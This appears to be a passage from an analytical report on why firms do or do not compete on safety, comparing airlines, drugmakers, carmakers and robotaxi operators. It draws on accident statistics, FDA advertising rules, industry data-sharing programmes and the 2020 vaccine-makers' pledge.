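Savage does not say how much each condition matters, but a comparison with cars helps. Carmakers advertise safety even though several of the same conditions apply to them. Car buyers differ in how cautious they are, and some think that accidents only happen to other people. Carmakers can compete on styling and horsepower, and they must meet federal minimum standards. The clearest differences between the two industries are in what buyers and firms know. Crash tests give both information about a car's safety, but nobody can run a test like that on an airline, because its safety depends on the training, maintenance work and decisions of thousands of people.

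### Why airlines have not raced to the bottom

If passengers can't tell a safe airline from a dangerous one, economic theory predicts that no airline can charge more for being safer, so each will cut its spending on safety until all offer the least safety they can get away with. Savage doesn't think this has happened.

One reason is that even the lowest level of safety an airline would choose is not very low. An airline that has a crash loses an aircraft, compensates victims and pays higher insurance premiums. In Savage's model, it keeps spending on prevention until an extra dollar saves only a dollar in expected crash costs. Spending less would lose the airline money even if passengers didn't notice.

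Passengers may also recognise a "notorious" airline, Savage's term for one that is much less safe than the others, even if they can't rank the rest. They may suspect that its fares are too low to pay for proper maintenance, or hear bad reports from other people. Savage doesn't know how many crashes make an airline notorious, and demand usually recovers within months of a single crash.

Regulators can stop an airline from flying. In May 1996 a ValuJet plane caught fire and crashed near Miami, killing 110 people. Reports of maintenance irregularities at the low-cost airline followed. It suspended operations, and senior FAA officials resigned or retired, according to *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999). Regulation has also raised minimum safety standards. In the late 1970s small commuter airlines were at least six times as dangerous as large jet airlines. The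 FAA tightened their pilot-training, maintenance and equipment rules in 1978. In 1997 it extended the stricter rules for large airlines, which had applied to aircraft with more than about 30 seats, to those with as few as 10. Commuter flying became much safer, though Savage attributes most of this to larger aircraft with turboprop engines.

Airlines also learn from one another's mistakes. Two months after the ValuJet crash, a TWA flight crashed and killed 230 people. The White House set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore, and manufacturers and airlines formed their own coalition, according to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007). In February 1997 the commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), formed that autumn, adopted the goal. CAST studies data on accidents and near misses and agrees on safety measures,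 which airlines adopt voluntarily. By 2018 its members had adopted more than 100, according to the FAA.

ASIAS, the data-sharing programme, began in 2007 with seven airlines and now has over 220 member operators, including operators of business jets and helicopters. Reports from several airlines showed that the alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground sometimes went off when there was no danger, and pilots were starting to distrust it. ASIAS worked out which conditions set off the false alarms, CAST agreed on two changes, and reports of false alarms fell.

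Much of this information comes from people who report their own mistakes. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at an airport without a control tower. They voluntarily reported it to the FAA and explained that they had seen only the taxiway's lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. If a competitor could use such a report in an advertisement, crews and airlines would have good reason to stop making them. ASIAS therefore guarantees that members' data will be used only to improve safety.

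Carmakers need the same guarantee, but they can also advertise their results in published crash tests. The best data for comparing airlines' safety is the data they share in confidence. An airline that wanted to prove it was safer would have to reveal its own reports and persuade its rivals to reveal theirs. Avoiding safety claims and cooperating on safety may therefore reinforce each other more among airlines than among carmakers.

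CAST announced in 2007 that the fatal accident rate had fallen by 83%, more than the goal. CAST was only partly responsible, and the FAA also mentions new aircraft and regulations. Government and industry had chosen the goal just after five crashes between 1994 and 1996 in which nearly everybody on board died, a run that Savage calls highly unusual, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat even if nobody had done anything.

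Sharing data is also no use if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and failed to act on data and repeated warnings that the risk was growing, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. In a letter to the FAA, the accident investigators also cited a lack of proactive data sharing and safety analysis at the FAA and the army (NTSB 2026). The FAA did act at Denver, where in 2022 it changed the approach to one runway because of analysis by ASIAS, which began studying the risk of mid-air collisions in 2008.

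### Can competition on cost erode safety?

Voss worried all the more about airlines undercutting safer rivals because he did not expect regulators to keep raising the legal minimum. In many countries, a new safety rule must have benefits that justify its cost. Flying had become so safe that a new rule was unlikely to prevent a death soon, which made it hard to pass this test. His example was pilot fatigue. The public had demanded better rules after a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in February 2009, but the rules were meeting objections about cost. He therefore saw joint industry standards as the only alternative to letting market pressure reduce safety to the legal minimum.

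There is some evidence for the mechanism. Savage describes a study by Nancy Rose of 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986, which found that a drop in profitability from average to one standard deviation below it raised an airline's accident rate by 7.5%. When she divided the airlines by size, the link held only for small and medium-sized ones, and later research on US airlines from 1980 to 2002 found much the same. But a Canadian study found that among smaller airlines, the more profitable ones had more accidents. It is also hard to tell whether poor finances cause crashes or the reverse. New airlines that began flying jets in the early 1980s were no less safe than established ones, but those that started in the early 1990s were less safe.

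The overall figures don't show the decline that Voss feared. Savage estimated in 1999 that deregulation had caused 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year but saved 200 to 300 lives a year, because cheaper fares persuaded people to fly instead of drive. Deaths per passenger on US airlines fell by 95% in the two decades to 2018, according to the FAA. Cuts that haven't yet caused a crash wouldn't necessarily appear in these averages. The pilots at American said they were seeing such cuts in 2024, alleging that the airline had dropped overnight maintenance checks on aircraft that weren't due for scheduled work.

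Voss's proposal would also be less of a break with the norm than it sounds. An airline that joins an audited standard can say that it passed the audit without mentioning a competitor's crashes. Passengers would get something like a pass-or-fail crash-test rating, and airlines could keep their incident reports private.

### Where safety does enter the rivalry

Savage names two kinds of route on which passengers might choose an airline for its safety. The first is between rich and poor countries. He cites Arnold Barnett's study of flights from 2000 to 2007, which put the risk of death per flight at about 1 in 14 million on airlines from traditional first-world countries such as Canada and Japan, 1 in 2 million on those from newly rich or industrialising countries such as Singapore and Brazil, and 1 in 800,000 on those from other developing countries. If a life is valued at $10 million, the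 difference between the safest group and the least safe is worth about $12 a flight. Passengers don't need crash statistics to notice this difference, because they know which country an airline comes from.

The second kind is routes where small regional jets compete with larger aircraft. When Savage was writing, American split its flights between Chicago and Washington roughly equally between its Boeing 737s and the smaller jets of its sister company, American Eagle, while United mostly used its larger aircraft. Many passengers believed, rightly or wrongly, that small planes were less safe and that regional pilots were less experienced and worked longer hours. Savage gives no evidence on whether these beliefs affected passengers' choices or fares on either kind of route, and he suggests researching both.

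The most open recent attacks on another company's safety fit this pattern, because they also involve a visible difference between types of airline. JSX, a US charter company, sells seats on small jets. Under charter rules, its pilots don't need the 1,500 hours of flight experience required at ordinary airlines, and it doesn't have to follow the same passenger-screening standards. American Airlines and the main unions said the screening difference made JSX a security risk, and the unions said the pilot rules also made it less safe, according to Travel Weekly's *Charter carrier JSX in neighborhood feud with American Airlines*. Southwest warned the government that such charters would spread and make flying less safe. Its chief executive told a reporter, "This is nothing to do with competition, it's not about JSX" (Portland Press Herald). JSX accused its opponents of being "prepared to fabricate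 safety concerns" to keep out a rival, FLYING's *FAA Moves to Restrict Public Charter Flights* reported.

ALPA also compared two passenger deaths on ordinary airlines since February 2009 with 208 deaths on charter-type operators since 2010. AIN (2023), an aviation news service, called this a false equivalency. The charter total covered many sorts of flying, and AIN found no accidents in that period on the kind of public charter that JSX runs.

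The airlines made their case to regulators, and they attacked the rules JSX follows more than JSX itself. They have a commercial interest in stricter rules for a competitor, whether or not their safety argument is right. The unions have also used safety against foreign competitors. ALPA's *Protect U.S. Workers in International Aviation Agreements* claims that some foreign airlines' unfair business practices weaken safety. Airlines that operate under the same rules have more reason to avoid criticizing each other's safety, because criticism of one spreads more easily to the rest.

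## Why can drugmakers compete on safety only within limits set by regulators?

A drugmaker may tell doctors and patients that its medicine is safer than a competitor's, much as Mazda tells car buyers about its crash-test awards. But the drugmaker usually has to produce the evidence itself, and a regulator decides whether that evidence supports the claim. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision and also decides whether a medicine can go on sale.

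### What patients and doctors can see

Someone who gets a headache after taking a new pill can't tell whether the pill caused it, because people who take nothing get headaches too. A doctor sees more patients, but rarely enough of them on one drug to notice that it makes headaches slightly more common. This makes a medicine's safety close to a credence good, something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it.

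A clinical trial can help show whether a drug causes a side effect by giving some patients the drug and others a placebo, a dummy treatment. *Adverse Reaction Information in the Prescribing Information* (Herndon, 2019), a talk by a doctor on FDA's labelling policy team, gives an example. Rash occurred in 23% of patients on the drug and 16% of those on placebo, while back pain occurred in 12% and 13%. The company should list the rash as a side effect, and would normally leave out the back pain.

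These results go into the label, a long document for doctors whose text FDA approves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR § 201.57*, 2017), FDA can require a company to put risks of death or serious injury in a box headed "WARNING". A boxed warning also restricts advertising. Companies can normally run reminder ads, which Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of DTC Drug Advertising* (2026) describes as naming a drug but not its use. These ads don't have to list any risks, but companies can't run them for a drug with a boxed warning, except to advertise its price.

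Doctors can learn far more about a drug's safety from its label than passengers can learn about an airline's, though trials are usually too small to reveal very rare side effects. Labels are much less useful for comparing two drugs. Herndon shows figures from the labels of two migraine injections. In the first drug's trials, 18% of patients had a reaction where the needle went in, compared with 13% on placebo. In the second drug's trials, it was 43% or 45%, depending on the dose, compared with 38% on placebo. Each drug added only 5 to 7 percentage points, so most of the gap between them probably came from differences between the trials.

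Drugmakers test their products on different patients, for different lengths of time, and may count side effects differently, whereas IIHS crashes every car into the same barrier. Drug labels therefore often carry a disclaimer that side-effect rates from one drug's trials can't be directly compared with those from another's.

### What a company may claim

The fairest way to compare two drugs is a head-to-head trial, which gives one drug to some patients and the other to similar patients. US advertising rules don't mention such trials by name, but they make it hard to support a safety comparison without one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription Drug Advertising*, an advertisement is misleading if it suggests that a drug is safer than another in some respect and the company has not demonstrated this by "substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience". Substantial evidence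 means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the claim is true. Clinical experience counts only if the medical literature or other data document it adequately. Most drugs need adequate and well-controlled studies to support a comparison on the label itself.

FDA (2018) relaxed the advertising rule a little. Its nonbinding guidance allows companies to support some claims about an approved use with evidence that would not be enough to get a drug approved. The analysis still has to be statistically sound, and the company must not overstate what it found. Disclosing a study's weaknesses doesn't make a claim acceptable if the study can't support it. One of the guidance's examples of acceptable information is a head-to-head study of two blood-pressure drugs, so companies can tell doctors about comparisons that aren't on the label.

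FDA researchers found that comparative claims can persuade consumers that a drug is safer and more effective than the one it is compared with (Gaffney, 2014, *Comparative Claims in Advertising Make Drugs Seem Safer, More Effective*). The FDA has reason to be strict because a company could win customers with such a claim even if it were false.

The rules also cover implied claims about safety. In April 2025 FDA wrote to Mayne Pharma about slides promoting its contraceptive pill Nextstellis to health professionals. The slides called the pill's oestrogen, estetrol, "low-impact" and claimed it had a minimal effect on the liver. FDA objected that this suggested Nextstellis was safer than other pills containing oestrogen, and said it knew of no data showing this. One slide compared estetrol with another oestrogen, ethinyl estradiol, and cited two papers, but neither had compared them directly.

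Mayne did have a study comparing its pill with two others, and it marked several differences in hormone and clotting measurements as statistically significant. FDA replied that the researchers had not decided in advance how big a difference would matter, so the results could only describe what happened in that study. Readers were told on the preceding slide to draw no clinical conclusions from the results, but FDA did not think this was enough to correct the impression they gave. Mayne has since dealt with the problems, according to a later FDA letter.

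An airline can hint at its safety by praising its mechanics, and no regulator requires it to prove that they make its flights safer. A drugmaker needs substantial evidence even to call its product the "drug of choice," because that phrase is a claim of superiority, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug Advertising and Promotional Labeling section of the CDER Handbook*.

The FDA doesn't catch every violation. Pink Sheet's *Comparative Claims In Product Promotions* reports that the head of the FDA's drug-promotion office had to assure companies that the office was paying attention to comparative claims. In September 2025, the agency announced plans to regulate drug advertising more closely.

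### Losing to a safer drug

A company needs less evidence to warn about its drug than to make favorable claims about it. It must add a warning to the label as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes significant harm, even if that evidence isn't conclusive.

In Germany this sort of caution has led companies to tell doctors that other companies' products are safer. The best-known serious risk of the combined contraceptive pill is a blood clot in a vein, and the risk depends partly on which hormones the pill contains. *Dear Doctor Letter (Rote-Hand-Brief) for contraceptives containing dienogest and ethinylestradiol*, published by the German medicines regulator BfArM, announces a letter in which the drugmaker Jenapharm told doctors that pills containing the hormone levonorgestrel carry a lower clot risk than pills containing dienogest. In another letter, published by Zentiva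 and agreed with the German and European regulators, the makers of pills containing chlormadinone reported that these pills carry 1.25 times the clot risk of levonorgestrel pills.

The 1.25 figure comes from a study that looked back at women who were already taking one pill or the other, so differences between the women may explain part of it. The study was enough to support a warning, but a levonorgestrel pill's maker that wanted to advertise the same result in the United States would have to satisfy FDA that the study supported the claim.

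Carmakers are under no such pressure to publicise a competitor's better result. When the Jeep Patriot got the lowest grade in IIHS's harsher front-crash test, most Jeep dealers hadn't heard about it.

A comparison of safety can also keep a company out of a market entirely. In May 2025 FDA refused to approve a pill containing dienogest and ethinyl estradiol from the Spanish company Chemo Research. According to Global Key Solutions' *FDA CRL*, the main reason was a markedly higher risk of clots. FDA relied on the company's own safety study and on European data showing that users of the same combination had more clots than users of other combined pills. The pill lost to safer competitors because of FDA's comparison rather than customers' choices, and nobody can say how many American women would have chosen it.

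### Does licensing make companies stop competing on safety?

Licensing may weaken competition on safety. Every drug on sale has passed the FDA's test, so patients may assume that all of them are safe enough, and a company would then gain little by making a safer one.

There is something to this. FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its own risks, and a company doesn't generally have to show that its drug is safer than a competitor's. If it wants to claim that, it has to pay for a study that may go against it. Suppose that p is the company's chance of winning a head-to-head trial, G is what it gains if it wins, L is what it loses if the competitor turns out to be safer, and C is the cost of the trial. The trial is worth running only if

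pG − (1 − p)L > C

Suppose a company is considering a $50 million trial to compare the safety of its drug with a rival's, and winning would bring in $200 million while losing would cost $200 million. The company has to be more than 62.5% sure of winning to expect a profit, so it wouldn't run the trial if it thought the two drugs were about equally safe. A carmaker can't avoid a comparison this way, because IIHS chooses which cars to test and publishes the bad grades along with the good ones.

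But the threshold isn't the same for every drug, because it can depend on what else is available. A dienogest pill called Valette had been on the European market since 1995, but the British regulator objected to its use against acne. According to the European Medicines Agency, one of its arguments was that patients had safer alternatives. The FDA also relied on a comparison with other pills when it refused to approve Chemo Research's pill. When one company makes a safer drug, regulators may expect more of the companies that come after it.

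Companies also keep trying to compete on safety after approval. Long before the letter about Nextstellis, Novartis received a warning letter about a promotional card that suggested its drug Exelon was safer than the evidence showed, according to FDAnews' *Companies Must Focus on Substantial Evidence in Ads, Former FDA Official Says*. Companies wouldn't risk such letters if licensing had removed the rewards of looking safer.

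The objection is probably right about similar drugs already on sale, where neither company wants to pay for a trial it might lose. It is weaker for new drugs, which need approval from a regulator that knows what the older ones can do.

### Who does the checking

Cars, medicines and airlines all undergo safety checks, but the checks produce different information. IIHS is independent of carmakers and grades their models on the same tests, so any carmaker can quote a comparison it didn't pay for. The FDA mostly judges evidence that drugmakers supply and gives no grades, so drugmakers usually have no comparison to quote unless somebody has run a study. The FAA licenses airlines and can ground them, but it doesn't rank them, and meeting its standards doesn't set an airline apart from its American competitors.

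Drugmakers also have less reason than airlines to fear that talking about safety will remind customers of the danger. A television advertisement that names a drug and what it treats must already state the drug's major risks, in speech and in on-screen text at the same time, so viewers hear about the dangers anyway.

### The vaccine makers' promise

Askell and colleagues ask why drugmakers don't race to the bottom. Licensing must be part of the answer, because a company that cuts corners in its trials still can't sell the drug until a regulator is satisfied. But licensing reassures the public only if people trust the regulator, and in 2020 many Americans doubted that the FDA would be allowed to take its time reviewing a COVID-19 vaccine.

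The timing of a COVID-19 vaccine approval had become a political issue before the November presidential election, according to Citeline's *Pharma Stands Up To Trump Pressure With COVID-19 Vaccines Science Pledge*. In early September, seven drug-industry chief executives published an open letter about political considerations, Dyer (2020) reported in the medical journal BMJ. On 8 September the heads of nine companies working on vaccines signed a joint pledge. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. In the text, which Pfizer published, they promised to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after showing that a vaccine was safe and effective in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing.

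Formally, the companies gave up very little. The pledge notes that FDA already required evidence from large randomised trials. Under the pledge, a company with convincing early results could still apply before its trial ended. The pledge did add a promise from the companies themselves, which would matter if FDA came under pressure to accept weaker evidence.

One company could have competed openly on safety by making this promise alone and advertising it. That would have invited people to wonder about the other eight companies, but it wouldn't have protected the company that made the promise. PharmTech's *Vaccine Developers Pledge to Stand with Science* reports that the speed of the work and the appearance of political interference had undermined confidence in COVID-19 vaccines generally. Somebody frightened by one rushed vaccine would probably have been slower to accept the others.

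Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rushed vaccine has a 10% chance of going badly wrong, and that the resulting loss of public trust would cost each of the nine companies $3 billion. Rushing then creates an expected loss of $300 million for each company. If being first is worth $1 billion, the company that rushes still comes out ahead, while the other eight have a combined expected loss of $2.4 billion. Each company therefore has a reason to promise not to rush in exchange for the same promise from all the others.

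The pledge had no penalties for companies that broke it. But a chief executive whose company did so would have had to explain why after signing in public, and the other eight companies would have had strong reason to point it out.

The pledge also left each vaccine maker free to try to be first. The companies agreed on what they had to show before applying, whereas in the smog case the government accused the carmakers of agreeing on when to release new equipment.

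## How many accidents does it take to rank firms by safety?

Shoppers can compare cars by their crash tests, and a head-to-head trial can show which of two drugs is safer. Without such tests, the only way to rank companies is to count the harm their products have done. This takes a few years for cars but would take centuries for airlines.

### Accidents per what?

A count of accidents means little without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, count 16 crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis in 2023 and 47 in 2024 that were probably serious enough to report to the police. But Waymo drove so much further in 2024 that its crashes per million miles fell from 1.75 to 1.18.

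The right measure of exposure depends on the product. Most airline accidents happen shortly after take-off or before landing, so a long flight is about as risky as a short one, and it makes sense to count flights. For cars, IIHS calculates driver deaths in each model per million vehicle-years, because registration records show how many of each model are on the road but not how far people drive them.

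Even a correct rate can mislead if different people use the products. Muscle cars have high death rates "mainly because of how they're driven", according to the president of IIHS in IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026). The institute tries to correct for this with a formula that it sets out in IIHS's *Procedure for calculating driver death rates by vehicle make and series* (2026):

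Adjusted rate = raw rate × (1 + 1.48P) / 1.30

Here P is the share of women aged 25 to 64 among the drivers killed in that model. These women are a comparatively low-risk group, so a model with a high P is probably more dangerous than its raw rate suggests. The adjustment hardly changes the rate when P is a fifth, raises it by about a third when P is a half, and lowers it by 23% when P is zero.

The formula can't correct for speed or mileage. IIHS suspects that some owners of cheap cars work two jobs and drive more miles a day than richer people. The Volkswagen Atlas shows how much the formula leaves unexplained. Crashes with the two-wheel-drive version killed 94 drivers of other vehicles per million vehicle-years, and crashes with the four-wheel-drive version killed 13. The difference between the two versions can hardly explain a sevenfold gap, so most of it must come from who drives them,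 where they are driven, and luck.

Medicines have the same problem. If doctors save a new drug for patients who did badly on the old one, the new drug will look more dangerous even if it isn't.

### Sixty-eight accidents

Suppose two firms have the same exposure and one is twice as risky as the other. In the long run, it will have two-thirds of their accidents. If the firms were equally safe, each accident would be as likely to happen to one as to the other, like a coin toss. Ranking the firms therefore means telling a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time from a fair one. The number of accidents this takes is about

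N = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]²

= [(0.98 + 0.40) / 0.167]² ≈ 68

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equally safe firms to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Both values are conventional in statistics, and greater certainty would require data on more accidents.

The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett put the risk of death on airlines from rich countries at about 1 in 14 million flights for 2000–2007. If two such airlines each flew a million flights a year, one with that risk and the other with twice as much, they would have about three fatal crashes between them every 14 years. Reaching 68 crashes would take about 320 years.

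This calculation treats Barnett's figure as an accident rate, but it is the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight dies. A crash that kills 28 of 280 people therefore counts for a tenth as much as one that kills everybody, and fatal accidents are more common than 1 in 14 million flights. If half the passengers died in a typical one, the wait would be about 160 years instead of 320. But flying has also become safer. Figures in Barnett (2013), in *Moving Up*, imply a risk of about 1 in 20 million flights for rich countries in 2008–2012, which would raise the 320 years to about 450. Both airlines would have replaced all their aircraft and staff several times long before then.

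Cars are much easier to rank. In IIHS's latest figures, which cover deaths from 2021 to 2024, the Nissan Sentra had 81 driver deaths per million vehicle-years and the Nissan Versa, another small car, had 164. With 100,000 of each on the road, about 8 Sentra drivers and 16 Versa drivers would die each year, so the two models together would reach 68 deaths in less than three years.

The time needed to rank firms by safety grows quickly as the difference between them shrinks. The table uses the same two airlines and the same number of cars, with the safer airline at 1 in 14 million and the safer car at the Sentra's rate.

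| Risk of the worse firm or model | Accidents needed | Time for two airlines | Time for two car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as high | 29 | 100 years | under 1 year |
| 2 times as high | 68 | 320 years | 3 years |
| 1.5 times as high | 194 | 1,100 years | 10 years |
| 1.25 times as high | 633 | 3,900 years | 35 years |

Most cars have a lower driver death rate than the Sentra (the average is 37 per million vehicle-years), so ranking two typical models takes longer. A carmaker whose model is 25% safer than a competitor's could not prove it from deaths before both models went out of production, which is one reason crash tests are useful.

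### What researchers found when they tried to rank airlines

*Airline Safety* (1979) compared the fatal accidents of 18 US domestic airlines and 40 international flag carriers. The American airlines' records differed less than would be expected from chance alone, and the paper found no real basis for calling any of them especially safe or dangerous. The flag carriers differed far more. Large airlines based in "Westernized" countries had clearly better records than those from most of the Middle East, Eastern Europe and Latin America.

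Three decades later, Barnett (2010), in *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, found the same pattern among countries. The risk was about 17 times as high in the least safe group of countries as in the safest, a gap far too large to be luck, but he found no statistically significant differences within each group. This fits the arithmetic, because a 17-fold gap can be detected after fewer than ten accidents.

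Airlines within a group may still differ in safety. One could be twice as dangerous as its rivals for decades without anyone being able to tell from its crashes. An airline that wanted to advertise itself as safer would usually have no evidence for the claim, and neither would anyone who claimed that the airlines were all equally safe.

Gaps between groups of countries can also narrow. Barnett found that risk in the middle group, which includes Brazil, China and South Korea, fell from 1 in 2 million flights in 2000–2007 to 1 in 6.6 million in 2008–2012. That was still three times the risk in rich countries, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. His test works like the coin toss. The middle group had 27% of the two groups' combined flights, so if they were equally safe, each fatal crash had a 27% chance of being in the middle group. The middle group's share of the crashes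 was not significantly higher than that.

When Barnett counted passengers instead of flights, the threefold difference almost disappeared. The risk was 1 in 16 million per passenger in the middle group and 1 in 18 million in rich countries. The middle group's fatal crashes involved planes with an average of 62 people on board, while its average flight carried 115. Barnett recommends reporting both measures because neither is clearly better, though an airline would presumably use only one in an advertisement.

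Routes matter too. Savage suggested that passengers might choose an airline for its safety on flights between rich and poor countries, where the difference between airlines seemed large. But slides by Barnett (2005) give the risk on such flights in 2000–2004 as 1 in 1.5 million for both rich and poor countries' airlines. If that is right, a passenger on those routes was no safer with the rich country's airline. Five years of crashes on a limited set of routes could easily hide a real difference, though, and *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* (1989) had reported an eightfold gap between rich and poor countries' flag carriers that their route structures could not explain.

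The 1989 paper also found that new American jet airlines had 12 times the death risk per flight of established ones in 1979–86. Most of the new airlines had perfect records, so a few must have accounted for the whole difference. But Savage reports that jet airlines founded in the early 1980s were no less safe than established ones. With so few crashes, researchers can reach opposite conclusions by choosing a different period or measure.

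### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Many firms have had no serious accidents at all, but this doesn't mean that their products carry no risk. Suppose that 3,000 patients take a new drug in a trial and none of them has liver failure. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So the trial can rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks higher than

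p = 3/n = 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a million people then took the drug, a trial with no cases of liver failure would still be compatible with about 1,000 cases among them.

The same rule applies to cars. Six of the models in IIHS's latest figures had a driver death rate of zero. IIHS's *Driver death rates by make and model* says a model can qualify for the list with 100,000 vehicle-years over four years. A model with that little exposure and no deaths could still have a true rate as high as 30 per million vehicle-years, not much below the average of 37. Some of the six models probably had far more exposure than the minimum, so their zeros are stronger evidence of a low death rate. IIHS gives a range of uncertainty with each rate and considers its averages for whole classes of vehicle more reliable than its rates for single models.

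Because trials miss rare side effects, drug regulators also collect reports from doctors and patients after a drug goes on sale. These reports help regulators notice unexpected problems. They can't show which of two drugs is safer, because doctors report only some of the cases they see, and they report more when a drug is new or in the news. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug. If one contraceptive pill has 300 reports of blood clots and another has 100, the first may have three times as many users. Public lists of AI incidents have the same weakness, since nobody knows how many conversations or tasks the incidents came from.

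To compare two pills properly, researchers need to know how many women took each one and what happened to them. Even then, they would need more than 600 clots to reliably detect a difference as small as the 1.25-fold one in the German letter about chlormadinone pills.

### Self-driving cars

Robotaxis come closer than any other AI product to having the data needed for a fair ranking. Since 2021, US companies have had to report crashes involving automated cars to NHTSA, and Waymo voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver.

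Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by June 2026. Waymo claims they had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody. The 95% figure means about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS, independently compared robotaxis with human drivers using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The raw data weren't comparable, because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, including scrapes in car parks, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers removed duplicates, read the description of each remaining incident, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 incidents, 159 passed, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with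 no driver. On this basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. It did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, but it had only two crashes there.

Both studies find that Waymo crashes less than human drivers, but their estimates of the human crash rate differ. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes, which raises its estimate by about half. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense areas have more crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area. This difference in weighting probably explains most of the fivefold gap. Waymo's own injury crash rate is 0.67, which is about 90% below its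 estimate for human drivers and about 47% below the estimate by Teoh and colleagues. The second comparison is biased against Waymo because it counts almost every injury in a Waymo crash but leaves out many in human crashes.

For *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) interviewed several other researchers who doubt that either baseline is fair. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan points out that Waymo has mostly driven on slow city streets. Both studies partly address this by leaving out human crashes on freeways. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon says that about half of Waymo's miles in California have no passenger, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half the Waymos in the crashes they studied were empty. They call this a statistical bias, but say it may also be a real benefit, as long as robotaxis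 don't add to traffic.

Koopman's other objection is harder to answer. Waymo often updates its software, and an update could make the cars more dangerous overnight, so he would restart the count after each major change. That would be fairer, but it would leave far fewer miles for judging each version.

Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. By January 2026, the cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they weren't directly responsible for either. That is one per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, but with one fewer crash Waymo would have looked better. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but by the rule of three the true rate could still have been nearly three times the human rate in the same cities. Waymo's head of safety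 research accepts that there aren't enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman thinks it will take about 2 billion miles, over which average American drivers would cause about 25 deaths.

Professional drivers might be a better baseline than the general public, since they are the people robotaxis would replace. In July 2026 Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* claimed that New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars were 14 times safer than the city's average driver, and that Waymo did worse than them on severe crashes. The researchers have since retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in New York's crash data, according to an editor's note on an article by Nessen (2026). Waymo says there is no good public data for such a comparison.

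None of this makes it possible to rank robotaxi companies by safety. Cruise, which General Motors owned and has since closed, had 50 crashes in the IIHS study that were probably serious enough to report to the police, and Amazon's Zoox had 10, but neither company published its miles in enough detail to calculate a rate. Without those figures, Waymo can advertise that it is safer than human drivers, but not that it is safer than Zoox. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo supports a rule that would make every company disclose its miles. Waymo would presumably do well under such a rule, and a competitor with a worse record would have a good reason to oppose it.

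### Can near misses fill the gap?

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so counting them instead could shorten the wait. If both airlines had 100 near misses for every fatal crash, it would take about three years instead of 320 to tell the airlines apart.

The ratio of minor to serious crashes often varies. Waymo's own figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, but 95% fewer serious ones. Robotaxis also have a different mix of crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about one in six for human drivers, while collisions at intersections, the most common kind for people, have almost disappeared. Anyone who used minor crashes to predict serious ones would have underestimated how much safer Waymo was. Another company's cars could differ in the opposite way, with few minor crashes but a larger share of serious ones.

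Counts of near misses also depend on who reports them. An airline that encourages pilots to admit mistakes will have more reports than one that punishes them for it, and will look more dangerous. Automatic records avoid this problem but can have others. Certain flight conditions set off the false ground alarms that ASIAS investigated, so an airline that often flew in those conditions would have had more alarms without being in more danger.

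Near misses predict accidents best when only luck prevented an accident. When a helicopter and a jet pass too close together, most of the defences that should keep them apart have already failed, and data on the helicopter route near Reagan airport had shown the risk growing before the 2025 collision. Near-miss counts are more reliable for following one firm over time, while its routes and reporting rules stay the same, than for comparing it with another. They are useful to an airline checking whether it is getting safer, or to a group like ASIAS that looks for hazards its members share, but of little use to a passenger choosing between airlines.

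## When does one firm's accident become its rivals' problem?

One crash is too little evidence to rank two airlines by safety, but it can still change how many people fly with each of them. A competitor gains the passengers who switch to it and loses any of its own passengers who put off flying.

Take two airlines of equal size. Suppose the one that crashed loses a share d of its customers, a fraction s of those customers move to the rival, and a share f of the rival's own customers stop flying. The spillover on the rival is then

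spillover = s × d − f

If a crash costs one airline 20% of its customers and half of them switch to a rival of the same size, the rival gains 10%. The rival gains customers overall only if fewer than 10% of its own stay at home. A carmaker whose competitor has a dangerous model can expect to lose few customers this way, because few people give up driving, but an airline can't assume its customers will keep flying.

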